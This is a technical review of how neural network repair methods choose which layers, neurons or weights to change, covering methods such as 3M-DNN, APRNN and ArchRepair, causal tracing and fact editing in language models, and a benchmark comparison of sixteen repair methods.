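Restricting the repair to one layer may force a larger change than necessary. In *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, Refaeli and Katz (2021) present 3M-DNN, which changes several layers by splitting the network into parts and repairing one layer in each. You et al. include 3M-DNN in their comparison of 16 repair methods.

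Their toy network has one input and two outputs. For an input of 1, the activations and outputs are as follows:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Second hidden layer | 0.01 | 100 |
| Third hidden layer | 10 | 1 |
| Output | 11 | −11 |

The second output should be higher than the first by at least 0.1. If only one layer may change, the smallest repair lowers a single output weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21. The first output then falls to −11.1, just below the second.

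To change two layers, 3M-DNN cuts the network at the second hidden layer and picks new values for that layer, here 0 and 100. Changing one weight by 0.01 makes the first part of the network produce those values. The second part must then turn them into the right answer. With these values, the 10 in the third hidden layer becomes 0, so raising one output weight from −1 to 1.1 is enough. The outputs are then 1 and 1.1, and the total change is 2.11.

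The second repair is smaller because a large weight between the two hidden layers multiplies the first neuron's activation by 1,000, so a tiny change before that weight has a big effect after it. Refaeli and Katz prefer this repair because they expect a smaller change to disturb the network less, but the example supports this only weakly because both repairs move the two outputs by a total of 22.1 on this input. Setting a neuron to zero may also do more harm elsewhere than a change of 0.01 suggests, so equal changes to weights in different layers are not equally risky.

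Finding good values for the layer at the cut is the hard part. 3M-DNN searches a grid of possible changes and solves a repair problem for each part of the network at every grid point it visits. Refaeli and Katz compared three ways of searching. Random choice did badly. A greedy search, which always moves to the neighboring point whose repairs change the network least, did about as well as Monte Carlo tree search, which also explores less promising directions.

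They then tested whether changing a second layer helps, on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons. They ran 2,000 repairs with one failing image and 2,000 with two. In the table, the size of a repair is its largest change to any weight, averaged over the runs.

| Failing images | Size, last layer only | Size, two layers | Accuracy after repair, last layer only | Accuracy after repair, two layers |
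|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0307 | 0.0305 | 93.94% | 93.97% |
| 2 | 0.0464 | 0.0459 | 91.63% | 91.78% |

Changing the second layer as well gained 0.03 points of accuracy in one case and 0.15 in the other. The greedy search starts with no change at the cut, which is equivalent to ordinary last-layer repair, so it was unlikely to do worse. In most runs it evidently found little or nothing better within its 1,000-second limit, whereas last-layer repair usually took less than a minute. Both methods sometimes did very badly, lowering accuracy to about 58.5% to correct a single image.

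Refaeli and Katz ran one experiment that changed three layers. In an hour, the search found a repair with a largest change of 0.251, about eight times the average for two layers. A three-layer repair can in principle be at least as small as a two-layer one, so the larger change reflects the difficulty of the search. None of these experiments compares two layers with the best single layer, which may not be the last layer.

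### One layer's weights and the later biases

APRNN, a method by Tao and colleagues, repairs an ordinary network with one set of weights. It frees the weights of a chosen layer k and the biases of that layer and every later one. Freeing the later biases adds little difficulty because the network adds them to its sums without multiplying them by any of the free weights. The output therefore stays linear in all the free weights and biases as long as no neuron switches on or off.

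APRNN makes sure of that with extra inequalities. For every repair input, each neuron from layer k onward has to stay on its side of zero. In the two-neuron example, h2 must remain off at x = 0.5, which requires

0.5·(1 + Δ2) − 1 + Δ3 ≤ 0

With the same three numbers allowed to change, the smallest repair becomes Δ1 = 0.6, Δ2 = 1.2 and Δ3 = −0.1. The total change grows from 1.73 to 1.9, but the repair now works in an ordinary network and causes no jump.

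The extra inequalities make the linear program larger. When the second layer of the small digit classifier is free to change, each image needs 100 inequalities for that layer's neurons as well as the nine for its class, so 100 images need 10,900 inequalities instead of 900. The extra inequalities can also rule out a repair that needs a neuron to switch on or off. In that case, APRNN can try holding the neurons in the states that some other input produces.

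An example from the paper shows how changing a later bias can make a repair smaller. A network outputs 0.25 for the input −1.5 and −0.25 for the input −0.5, and both outputs should lie between −0.1 and 0.1. APRNN's repair changes one first-layer weight by 0.6 and the output bias by 0.3. If only the first layer could change, the smallest repair would change the same weight and a hidden bias by 0.6 each.

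APRNN has no step that selects the starting layer k, so the engineer has to supply it. Tao and colleagues used a different layer for each digit classifier they repaired. The repair set was 100 foggy images. Drawdown and generalization are in percentage points.

| Network | APRNN: layer | APRNN: drawdown, generalization | PRDNN: layer | PRDNN: drawdown, generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 neurons wide | Second | 1.3, 31.5 | First | 2.1, 23.3 |
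| 9 layers, 100 neurons wide | Sixth | 2.7, 19.1 | Sixth | 9.6, 9.2 |
| 9 layers, 200 neurons wide | Seventh | 1.4, 24.7 | Second | 3.9, 6.6 |

APRNN did better on all three networks, but the two methods used the same layer only in the middle row. None of the six repairs used the last layer.

APRNN also works on larger networks than PRDNN can handle. Tao and colleagues used both methods to try to repair 50 misclassified photographs by changing one late layer in each of two large image classifiers, ResNet152 (60 million weights) and VGG19 (144 million). PRDNN ran out of memory. APRNN took between 32 and 61 minutes, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.33 points. APRNN did much worse on small digit classifiers with smooth activation functions, where it has to push each neuron's sum into a range where the function is straight or nearly straight. Repairing 100 images there lowered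 accuracy on ordinary images by 25 points with one function and 42 with another.

For a specification over regions, APRNN first changes the network, starting from the front, so that each region lies within a single linear piece. It then has to repair only the corners of the regions. On the ACAS Xu network that violates the eighth property, APRNN adjusted the earlier layers this way and then repaired the last one. In 102 seconds it produced a network that provably satisfies all five applicable safety properties across their whole five-dimensional regions, whereas PRDNN could guarantee properties only on planes.

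This approach is limited by the number of corners, which doubles with every dimension. A region in which 16 pixels of a digit vary independently has 65,536 corners, and repairing it took 3.7 hours. Repairing a region in which 784 pixels vary is far from feasible.

### Ranking blocks and layers by a score

When repairing every candidate would take too long, a repair method can use a score to choose among them. SHARPEN, for example, ranks whole layers before it examines neurons. *ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) scores blocks, which are groups of consecutive layers that work as a unit in networks such as ResNet.

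ArchRepair combines two scores from earlier methods. It computes each neuron's Tarantula score s_j and its average gradient g_j on the failing inputs, then multiplies them after comparing the gradient with the network-wide average G:

combined score = s_j · |g_j − G| / (largest |g − G| of any neuron)

ArchRepair marks the highest-scoring neurons, for example the top 50, and repairs the block that contains the most of them. To change the block's structure, it tries different operations between the layers, such as convolution, pooling or a direct connection, and keeps the best one for each link. It also retrains the block's weights.

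Qi and colleagues tested the choice by repairing each of four blocks in two networks. The table shows accuracy after repair and, in brackets, how many of the top 50 neurons are in the block.

| Block | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 85.0% | 85.2% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
| 1 | 85.4% (8) | 82.1% (4) | 46.1% (4) | 45.8% (0) |
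| 2 | 86.4% (1) | 84.3% (8) | 46.3% (2) | 46.6% (0) |
| 3 | 85.1% (17) | 89.6% (42) | 47.1% (4) | 47.8% (48) |
| 4 | 88.3% (24) | 87.3% (0) | 47.4% (40) | 46.3% (0) |

Repairing the block with the most marked neurons gave the best accuracy in all four cases. But for each network the same block was best on both data sets, so this is closer to two successes than four, and random guesses would be right twice in a row one time in 16. Among the other blocks, the counts predict little. In ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, repairing block 4, which has no marked neurons, raised accuracy by 2.1 points, while repairing block 2, which has eight, lowered it. The best block was the last in one network and the second-to-last in the other.

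Choosing the right weights explains only part of the gains in this table. In a preliminary test, Qi and colleagues kept the structure fixed and trained only the neuron, layer or block with the largest gradient. In three networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by less than 0.2 points whichever unit they trained. Training the whole network raised accuracy by 0.7 and 2.1 points in two of the networks and lowered it by 0.4 in the third, and took about 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as training a single unit. ArchRepair also used more failing images than this test, so its new structure can't explain all of the difference in gains.

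Another approach is to intervene in each layer to measure what it can contribute. Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) used their system, *DeepProv*, mainly to protect image and malware classifiers from adversarial inputs. It changes activations while the network runs and leaves the weights unchanged. DeepProv records which neurons are active on each input and trains a second network to distinguish the records of normal inputs from those of adversarial ones. The second network was 99% accurate, and the neurons it relies on most become candidates for repair.

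DeepProv silences neurons that are active only on adversarial inputs and moves the activations of other candidates toward their usual values on normal inputs. It then scores every action by its measured effect:

trade-off score = change in accuracy on normal inputs + average change in accuracy on adversarial inputs

An action that loses 2 points on normal inputs and gains 10 on adversarial ones scores 8. DeepProv sorts the actions in each layer by this score, discards those that score zero or less, and applies the rest one after another, checking the combined result. Repairing a single layer improved accuracy on adversarial inputs by about 55% on average, and in some cases silencing one neuron improved it by 20%. The score gives both kinds of input equal weight, so it suits a system under constant attack better than one that rarely receives adversarial inputs.

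### Choosing a layer in practice

If the network is small enough, the most reliable way to choose a layer is to repair each one separately and compare the results. For SqueezeNet with 400 photographs, this took Sotoudeh and Thakur 18 minutes with all the layers running in parallel and 67 minutes one after another. With 752 photographs, it took 1 hour 26 minutes in parallel and 4 hours 10 minutes one after another. Fine-tuning all the weights once on the larger set took between 1 hour 22 minutes and 2 hours 33 minutes, so trying every layer in parallel can be as fast as a single fine-tuning run.

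The engineer should wait until every layer's repair has finished. On SqueezeNet, repairing the layer that finished fastest did the most damage in two of the four experiments and lost at least 31 points in the other two. The engineer also needs ordinary inputs outside the repair set to compare the layers, and a separate set to measure the drawdown of the chosen one. Sotoudeh and Thakur used the same 500 or so images to pick the best layer and to report its drawdown, so their best figures are probably a little optimistic.

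Ranking candidates by a score makes sense when each repair takes a long time. Training and repairing one network with ArchRepair or a competing method took about 12 hours on average on CIFAR-10, while computing the score takes only a forward and a backward pass over the repair data. Because such scores have been tested on so few networks, repairing the two or three highest-ranked candidates is safer than repairing only the first.

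Trying the last layer first takes the least computation. That layer often has the fewest weights, and repairing it is a linear problem without any decoupling or extra inequalities. If the repair is infeasible or the drawdown is too high, the engineer can move back one layer and try again. On the ACAS Xu network, this approach would have succeeded at the first attempt. On the digit classifier, moving back one layer would have taken 11 minutes and reduced the drawdown from 5.9 points to 2.4.

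## Are the weights that score highest the ones worth changing?

Most localization scores rest on the assumption that the parts most responsible for a failure are the best parts to change. Whether that is true depends on what "responsible" means. A neuron or weight can be responsible in at least three senses:

- It is active when the network fails. Spectrum formulas such as Tarantula measure this.
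- It contributes to the wrong output. Forward impact and CARE's interventions measure this.
- Changing it can correct the failure without breaking other answers. Only a successful repair can show this.

In the three-weight example, these senses apply to different weights. On the failing input, the weights w1, w2 and w3 contribute 2, −3 and 0 to the score s, which should be positive. The first two neurons are active, but only w2 lowers s. The smallest repair, which the linear program in the previous section found, doesn't change w2. It raises w1, whose contribution was already positive, and lowers w3, which has no effect on s for this input.

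Researchers usually can't check a score against the true location of the fault, because nobody wrote a fault into the network. Sohn and colleagues leave open whether a misbehaving network contains a fault at all, and they point out that nobody can compile a benchmark of the causes of misbehavior like the ones that exist for software bugs. When they tested the first version of Arachne, they knew which inputs failed but not which weights caused the failures. Vares and Johnson also list the lack of standard benchmarks as an obstacle to causal repair.

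### Which weights the small example needs

The example is small enough to test every possible choice of weights. With the same margin of 0.1 as in the linear program, the changes Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3 must satisfy

2·Δ1 + Δ2 ≥ 1.1

3·Δ1 + 4·Δ2 + 2·Δ3 ≤ 0.9

No change to a single weight corrects the failing input while keeping the passing input correct. Correcting the failing input with w1 alone takes an increase of at least 0.55, but an increase above 0.3 breaks the passing input. With w2 alone, the increase must be at least 1.1 to correct the failing input, but anything above 0.225 breaks the passing one. Changing w3 doesn't affect the failing input.

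If w1 and w2 can both change, Δ2 must be at least 1.1 − 2·Δ1 and at most (0.9 − 3·Δ1)/4. Both conditions can hold only if Δ1 is at least 0.7, so the smallest repair is Δ1 = 0.7 and Δ2 = −0.3. The table lists the smallest repair for each choice of weights.

| Weights free to change | Smallest repair (Δ1, Δ2, Δ3) | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| Any one weight | None | n/a |
| w1 and w2 | (0.7, −0.3, 0) | 1.0 |
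| w1 and w3 | (0.55, 0, −0.375) | 0.925 |
| w2 and w3 | (0, 1.1, −1.75) | 2.85 |
| All three | (0.55, 0, −0.375) | 0.925 |

The first version of Arachne selects w1 and w2, which allow a repair only slightly larger than necessary. NeuRecover and the later version of Arachne select only w1, which allows no repair. BIRDNN selects the second and third neurons, and a repair that changes the weights leading out of them requires three times the smallest total change that would work.

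How useful it is to change a weight depends on which other weights can also change. Changing w3 alone can't repair anything, but w3 is the best weight to change together with w1. A ranking that scores each weight separately can't reflect this.

Which weights are worth changing also depends on how the engineer measures the size of a repair. If the aim is to minimize the largest single change instead of the total, the best repair is (0.5, 0.1, −0.5), whose largest change is 0.5. If w2 stayed fixed, the largest change would be at least 0.55, so w2 is now worth changing too.

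A general rule follows for any network and either measure of size. Suppose S is a set of weights and T contains all of S and some others. Then

smallest repair using T ≤ smallest repair using S

This is because every repair using S is also a repair using T that leaves the extra weights unchanged. Freeing more weights can therefore make an infeasible choice feasible, but never the reverse. The rule applies to the smallest repair that exists, which a search may fail to find when there are many weights.

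If the requirements are linear, a solver that minimizes the total change also does some of the localization. Whenever a repair exists, at least one repair with the smallest total change alters no more weights than there are inequalities. Here there are two inequalities, and the solver changes two of the three weights.

None of this protects inputs outside the specification. Suppose another input belongs to class A and produces the activations (0, 5, 4). Its original score is −15 + 16 = 1, which is correct. After the repair with w1 and w2, and also after the one with w1 and w3, its score is −0.5. In fact, every repair of this layer breaks it, because its activations are a combination of the other two inputs' activations:

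(0, 5, 4) = 2·(3, 4, 2) − 3·(2, 1, 0)

This input's score is therefore always twice the passing input's score minus three times the failing input's. Once those two inputs meet their margins, its score can't be higher than −0.5. Adding this input to the specification would make the whole layer infeasible, as two of SqueezeNet's layers were for PRDNN. The engineer would then have to change an earlier layer, but couldn't learn this from any score on the original two inputs.

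### Four ways to check a localization method

One way to check a localization method is to plant a fault in known weights and see whether the method finds it. The Arachne tests with noisy weights and the BDefects4NN tests with backdoored neurons did this. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) applies the idea to large language models. One of its two benchmarks injects a piece of new information into a small set of weights and tests whether localization methods identify those weights. The other uses text that the models had already memorized, for which no true location is known.

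Restoring the original weights removes a planted fault completely and breaks nothing, so at least one set of weights is certain to be worth changing, whereas such a set may not exist for a natural failure. Even for a planted fault, other weights may allow an equally good repair, and a test that accepts only the planted weights would count choosing them as an error.

The location of many planted backdoors is also unknown. Sun, Chen and colleagues created theirs by training finished networks for ten more epochs on data that included images with a trigger. The extra training could change every weight, so knowing that it caused the backdoor doesn't identify the weights that carry it. They say that comparing the attacked network with its clean version separates neurons that cause the error from those that are only active, but the comparison also flags neurons that the extra training changed for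 other reasons.

Another check is whether repeated runs select the same weights, but this only shows that a method is consistent. Sohn and colleagues take the overlap between Arachne's runs as a sign that its localization works, yet a method that always chose the first five weights in a layer would overlap perfectly and be useless. Low overlap isn't proof of failure either, since RepTran and ArachneW mostly chose different weights and repaired about equally well.

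Comparing the selected weights with randomly chosen ones tests usefulness more directly, provided that both sets are the same size and go through the same search. Failures are usually easier to correct by changing weights selected with the scores in Arachne, RepTran and CARE than by changing random ones, though the results are weakest on small networks and fairness tasks. The comparison shows only that the selected weights are better than average, not that they are the best ones.

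Researchers can also give the neurons selected by one method to another repair method. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* with INNER, which uses an interpretability technique called a model probe to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the misbehavior. They tested INNER on backdoors, adversarial attacks and ordinary wrong predictions, and report that other repair methods also improved when given the neurons INNER selected.

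Using INNER's neurons in other repair methods is a useful test because it separates the choice of neurons from the search that follows. If the neurons helped only INNER's own optimization, they might merely suit that procedure. But the improvement is relative to the neurons the other methods would have chosen, which may have been poor. A stronger test would give every repair method the neurons from every localization method, along with random sets of the same size.

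### Where a language model stores a fact and where to edit it

The best-known challenge to localization comes from research on editing facts in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layer that appears to store a fact is the best layer to change. The experiments used GPT-J, a transformer with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

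To find where the model stores a fact, they used causal tracing, which intervenes on activations in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the activations. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" and run it again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the recorded outputs of the feed-forward networks in a few adjacent layers, at one word or part of a word. Measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

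The tracing effect is the share that returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

For example, if restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.47, the effect would be 0.469 / 0.922, or about 0.51. Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time and scored each layer by its highest effect at any position in the prompt.

They then edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in the feed-forward network of a chosen layer. Its developers had used causal tracing, averaged over many facts, to choose the default layer, which is layer 6 in GPT-J. Each edit tried to make the model give a false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The measure of success was the rewrite score:

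rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the false answer, so a score of 1 means that the edit raised that probability to 1. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J had completed correctly and edited them at nine layers.

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were not easier to change there. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

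ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7% doesn't mean that ROME is sensitive to the choice of layer. The last layer probably accounts for much of the variation. When almost every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to predict, so a harder editing task would test it better.

Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks and methods. They edited the model to forget the correct answer, become more confident in it, give it despite a noisy prompt, or repeat the answer it had given to a noisy prompt. Besides ROME, they used MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of one or five layers. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left far more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the model was fine-tuned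 to give the correct answer to a noisy prompt, the task most similar to tracing itself. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

The results also held for a second data set, a smaller model (GPT2-XL), a localization method that sets activations to zero, and measures of how the edit affected paraphrases and related facts. However, both data sets use short English prompts about simple facts, and Hase and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

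They suggest that an edit can override a fact from a layer that does not store it. Each transformer layer adds information to what earlier layers have passed on, so a strong enough change in one layer can outweigh the contributions of several others. Causal tracing finds where the information is during a normal run, not where adding new information would have the desired effect. Similarly, in the three-weight example, raising w1 can outweigh the negative contribution of w2.

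Tracing did help identify the last word or word part of the subject's name as an important position in the prompt, and ROME works better on average when it edits there. Layer 6 also works very well as a default. But most of the other tested layers work nearly as well, so success at layer 6 is weak evidence that tracing found the right layer.

### Does tracing predict the best layer in other models?

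Causal tracing can give different layers for the same fact, depending on how the prompt expresses it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting and editing transformers, gives this example for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris:

| Prompt | Layer that tracing selects |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
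| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

These are only a few prompts, but an engineer choosing one layer needs a more stable answer. The paper concludes that tracing may not be suitable for locating knowledge in a single layer.

The relationship also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because Dream's tracing effects declined after the early and middle layers while editing continued to work well in many later ones.

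Two other localization methods, one using gradients and one that switches off feed-forward networks, closely agreed with tracing in both models, so the weak correlation in Dream is unlikely to come from a tracing error. Even when several methods agree on where a model recalls a fact, there may be other good places to change it.

The high correlation in LLaDA is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding. The correlation comes from comparing layers with one another, while they asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to choose the layer for that fact. Tracing could identify a good range of layers for a model without helping with individual facts.

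The most favorable evidence comes from *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that take both speech and text. Layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects gave better and more specific edits, and the paper concludes that tracing is a practical guide. But some of this evidence supports only the choice of word. For speech, tracing selected layers 27 to 29 whether it used the first or the last word of the subject. Edits that used the first word were better, but because the layers were the same, this result doesn't test the choice of layer.

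### When random parts work just as well

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that a successful edit at the selected location can be misleading evidence that the localization was right. It repeats an earlier experiment that tried to make a language model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that carry out attention within each layer.

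They trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones, and selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. The original method then adds a fixed vector to each selected head's activations. This vector points from the average activation for untruthful answers toward the average for truthful ones. With this method, changing the selected heads gave significantly better results than changing any of 16 random sets of 16 heads, many of which had no noticeable effect.

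Wang and Veitch suspected that the comparison favored the selected heads, because the same activations were used to choose the heads and to compute their vectors. If a head's activations barely distinguish truthful from untruthful answers, its vector will be mostly noise. So they replaced these vectors with ones they trained to make truthful answers more likely, still changing only the chosen heads. Training vectors for the selected heads then worked about as well as training them for all heads, but random sets of 16 heads often did just as well.

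They also trained single heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five were about as effective as training all the heads, and none of the five had scored high in the original selection. This helps explain the result for random sets. If about 5 in 24 heads can do the job alone, the chance that a random set of 16 contains at least one is

1 − (19/24)^16 ≈ 98%

Location still matters, since most single heads were less effective. But many locations work well, and the localization method was no better than chance at finding them. The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only rates given answers. Wang and Veitch think these heads may affect what the model recognizes as true without having a special role in what it writes.

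In neural network repair, how selected weights compare with random ones depends partly on how good the search is. If a weak search succeeds only with the selected weights, a better one might still succeed with random weights. Random selection did badly in RepTran's experiments even with 472 weights, but those experiments can't show how much a better search would narrow the gap between random and selected weights.

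Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found a similar result for fine-tuning. They looked for a task's circuit, the connected components that carry out the task. Each component is a single weight matrix in an attention head or feed-forward network. They intervened on each connection between components and kept the connections that affected the output most. They then fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B in three ways: training every component, only the 800 most important ones, or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and feed-forward components.

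On arithmetic, training only the 800 selected components gave better accuracy than training everything, but was not substantially better than training the randomly chosen ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that having fewer weights to train made the task easier, whichever weights they were. They also found that the components in a circuit change during fine-tuning. A circuit identified before fine-tuning leaves out components that the model would later use for the task, and freezing those components hinders learning.

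They expected localization to work better for factual knowledge, because circuits in feed-forward networks moved less than those in attention. To test this, they trained models to forget either biological knowledge or induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. They measured forgetting as 1 minus the accuracy on the material to forget, and retention as the accuracy on a separate set of questions.

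| Components trained | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Selected | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

For biology, the selected components beat the random ones by 2.0 percentage points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. For induction, the gaps were only 0.3 and 0.8 points. The pattern fits their explanation, but the advantage is modest even for biology.

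Localization beat random selection on other tasks when the circuit was larger. It also gave a substantial advantage on arithmetic when the circuit came from a model that had already gone through full fine-tuning. This supports the idea that the best components to train are those the finished model will use, but the method is impractical because it requires training the whole model first. A repair that changes only a few hundred weights probably shifts the circuits less than ten epochs of fine-tuning would, so outdated scores should be less of a problem for repair.

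### Testing the edit directly

Researchers editing facts can also try each layer and compare the results, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did with SqueezeNet. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tests edits across groups of layers and positions in the prompt instead of relying on the tracing results alone.

Direct testing is practical for layers because even a large model has at most a few hundred of them, but there are too many sets of individual weights to test them all. The three weights in the example form only seven sets, but 100 weights form about 10³⁰, and RepTran chooses from 4.7 million weights. A method that selects individual weights therefore needs a score or a solver to narrow the choice, but it can still test a few candidate sets, including a random one, on inputs it did not use for the repair.

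## Do localized repairs fix more and break less than global ones?

In the broadest comparison so far, You et al. ran 16 repair methods on five image classifiers. Methods free to change the whole network corrected about twice as many failing inputs as methods that change one layer or selected neurons, and broke only slightly more. Papers that introduce localized methods usually report the opposite. The methods also differ in the task they were built for, the data they use and how they change the weights, so the few experiments that vary only which weights can change are especially useful.

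### Sixteen methods under the same rules

You and colleagues found 36 repair methods in the literature and kept the 16 that were recent enough and that they could reproduce. Six of these are whole-model methods, which retrain or fine-tune the entire network:

- Apricot trains 20 smaller-data versions of the network, called submodels, on different parts of the training set. It then moves the network's weights toward those of submodels that classify a failing input correctly and away from those of submodels that don't.
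- Editable Training changes the training objective so that the network can learn its failing inputs with less damage to its other answers.
- FSGMix uses a few failing inputs to decide how to distort the training images, makes two altered copies of each image, and fine-tunes the network on the larger set.
- DeepRepair fine-tunes on training images that it has restyled to look like the failing ones.
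- HUDD groups failing inputs by the network's internal activity, picks images from the repair set that resemble each group, and retrains on them.
- HybridRepair looks for regions where training data are sparse, has people label a few new images there, and fine-tunes on those.

The two layer-level methods are 3M-DNN and REASSURE. REASSURE adds a small patch network that acts only on the linear piece containing the failing input. The eight neuron-level methods are Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover, I-REPAIR, VeRe, INNER, GenMuNN and DISTRREP. DISTRREP searches for a separate repair for each type of error and combines the repairs according to how dangerous the errors are.

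| Data set | Content | Network | Layers | Accuracy before repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits, 10 classes | LeNet5 | 8 | 97.90% |
| UTKFace | Faces, 2 classes | FaceNet | 11 | 90.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects, 10 classes | VGG16 | 42 | 86.22% |
| CIFAR-10S | The same objects, some without color | ResNet18 | 69 | 65.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | DenseNet121 | 249 | 71.70% |

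You and colleagues divided each data set into four parts. They trained the original network on the training set and took any extra data a method needed from the repair set. They used the validation set to choose which version of a repaired network to keep, and measured the result on the test set. The repair and test sets were two halves of the original test data. They ran each method three times on each data set.

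Earlier papers often split their data into fewer parts. You et al. cite the FSGMix and DeepRepair papers as examples of work that repaired models with validation or test data, or used the test set where a validation set was needed. Qi et al. used 100 failures from the test set to decide which neuron, layer or block to train, then measured accuracy on the same test set.

Choosing the best of several repairs by their test results can produce an apparent gain from luck alone. Suppose a repair changes a network's answers on 100 of 5,000 test images, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or introduce one. The net change in correct answers averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10. If an engineer tries ten such repairs and keeps the best, its expected gain is about 15 images, or 0.3 percentage points, even though none of the repairs improves the network's underlying accuracy.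 Many of the gains reported in this literature are no larger.

*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) also splits its data, 10,186 car images collected by Fujitsu, into four separate parts. The split in You and colleagues' study is weak only on ImageNet, where they took the validation images from the ordinary training set. The pretrained network they used had probably already seen those images.

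### What the methods fixed and broke

The table gives the averages for the three groups. The change in accuracy is relative, so a fall from 80% to 79.2% counts as −1%.

| Group | Repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model (6 methods) | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layer (2 methods) | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neuron (8 methods) | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

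Whole-model methods had the highest repair rate and accuracy, while layer methods broke the fewest answers. Neuron methods broke almost as many answers as whole-model methods but fixed half as many.

Of the 63 combinations of method and data set that gave a usable result, only 11 fixed more than 5% of the failing inputs without lowering accuracy, and 10 of those 11 used whole-model repair.

I-REPAIR's result on CIFAR-10 shows why the repair rate can mislead when it stands alone. I-REPAIR fixed 19.59% of the failing inputs, well above the whole-model average. But only 13.78% of the inputs were failing, and the repair also turned 7.36% of all inputs from right to wrong:

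change in accuracy = repair rate × error before repair − negative flip rate

= 0.1959 × 13.78 − 7.36 ≈ 2.70 − 7.36 = −4.66 percentage points

On the 5,000 test images, I-REPAIR corrected about 135 answers and broke about 368. With that many broken, it would have needed a repair rate of 53% to keep accuracy unchanged.

The same formula fits Apricot's result on CIFAR-10S. The error rate before repair was 34.46%, and Apricot fixed 2.62% of those errors, a gain of 0.90 points. But it also changed 1.33% of the answers from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by 0.43 points overall.

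A low negative flip rate can also be misleading, because a method that fixes almost nothing can have one. GenMuNN neither broke nor fixed anything on four data sets. VeRe, which ran only on CIFAR-10, broke 0.06% of the answers and fixed 0.53% of the failures. Both are among the three methods that never lowered accuracy. The third, FSGMix, is a whole-model method that made real corrections on all five data sets.

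At the other extreme, Editable Training fixed the answers for about 12.6% of all CIFAR-10S test images (36.49% of the failures) and broke them for 12.4%, so accuracy stayed almost the same although a quarter of the answers changed. Without this result, the whole-model group's average negative flip rate would fall considerably, to about 1.5% or lower, which is below the neuron methods' 1.72%. The difference in broken answers between the two groups therefore depends too much on one result to support a general claim in either direction.

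### Robustness and fairness

You et al. measured robustness by attacking each network with adversarial images. On MNIST, Apricot and Editable Training reduced the attacks' success rate from roughly 80% to 23% and 16%, respectively. They concluded that whole-model methods are more likely to preserve robustness. But HUDD, another whole-model method, made networks easier to attack on every data set and had the worst results overall. Among the neuron methods, I-REPAIR ranked in the top three on three data sets, while Arachne ranked in the bottom three on three data sets. INNER raised the attacks' success rate on MNIST to 99.7%.

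Their fairness measure is the gap between two groups' rates of true and false positives. Most repairs changed it little. Localized methods produced both the best and the worst results. INNER narrowed the gap on UTKFace by 33.66%, and 3M-DNN widened it by 44.06%. These percentages are large partly because the gap on UTKFace started small. INNER reduced it from about 0.020 to 0.013.

No method ranked in the top group on every measure. You et al. also tried combining the original network's answers with those of the repaired one, for example by averaging the two networks' confidence. They tested this on five repairs, including Apricot's on UTKFace, where the combination reduced unfairness, broken answers and successful attacks while keeping accuracy fairly high. This requires running two networks, or the same network several times, for every input.

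### Running time

Changing fewer weights does not reliably make a repair faster.

| Method | Weights it may change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | All | 13 h 46 min | 227 h 7 min | Unusable result |
| FSGMix | All | 9 min | 13 min | 25 h 32 min |
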